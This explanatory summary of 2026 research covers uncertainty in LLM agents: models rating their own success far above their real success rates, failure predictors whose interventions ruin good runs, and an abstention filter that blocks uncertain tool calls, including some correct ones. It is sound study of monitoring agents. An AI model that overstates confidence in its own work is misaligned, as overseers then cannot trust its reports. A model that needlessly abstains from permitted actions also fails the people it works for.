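Researchers can ask an agent to estimate its chance of success at any point in a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked a second copy of the same model for this estimate before, during and after 100 difficult programming tasks. After the work was finished, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were right. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, and 22% of its solutions were right.

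Estimates made before work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards (AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.58 for GPT, and 0.64 compared with 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5). These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, a plausible-looking solution may distract the reviewer from how hard the task was. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the run to 17% three quarters of the way through. It fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed, so stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended good runs as well as bad ones.

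Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for right and wrong solutions almost equally, so simple recalibration on labelled tasks would have helped more. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered them more for wrong solutions, although that difference may be due to chance.

Even an early and accurate warning can do harm if the response to it is poor. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure during a run, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's text. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without any intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise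 successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial on ALFWorld, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervening would help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. The agent in the trial failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best statistically clear gain was 2.8 points. On HotpotQA, where agents usually succeed, no intervention improved any model's results. One model's success rate fell from 64% to below 39%. Vasudev and colleagues tested only these two automatic responses, so their results don't show that pausing to ask a person would do similar damage.

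The best time to check an action is after the agent has written it and before the software carries it out, because the agent can generate the same tool call several times without changing anything in the world. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, generate each call two to five times and train a classifier on how much the versions differ. If the classifier rates the call as too uncertain, the agent says "I don't know" instead of acting.

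The score is the number of correct calls minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, with abstentions counting as zero. An agent with seven correct calls and three incorrect ones scores 0.4. If the filter blocks two of the incorrect calls and one of the correct ones, the score rises to 0.5. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the filter raised the score on a set of 10,000 requests from 0.34 to 0.45 using only the text of the calls, to 0.53 with token probabilities added, and to 0.54 with internal states added as well. On one set of simple Python calls, the text-only filter lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.69 because it blocked too many correct calls.

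These tests used small models and single requests, so they don't show how many failures such a filter would prevent over a long run. Checking every action would also multiply the computation needed to generate it by up to five. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that two runs with the same risk of failure can need different treatment, because opening the wrong file is easy to undo but sending an email to the wrong person isn't. An agent could therefore make the repeated calls only for actions it can't undo.
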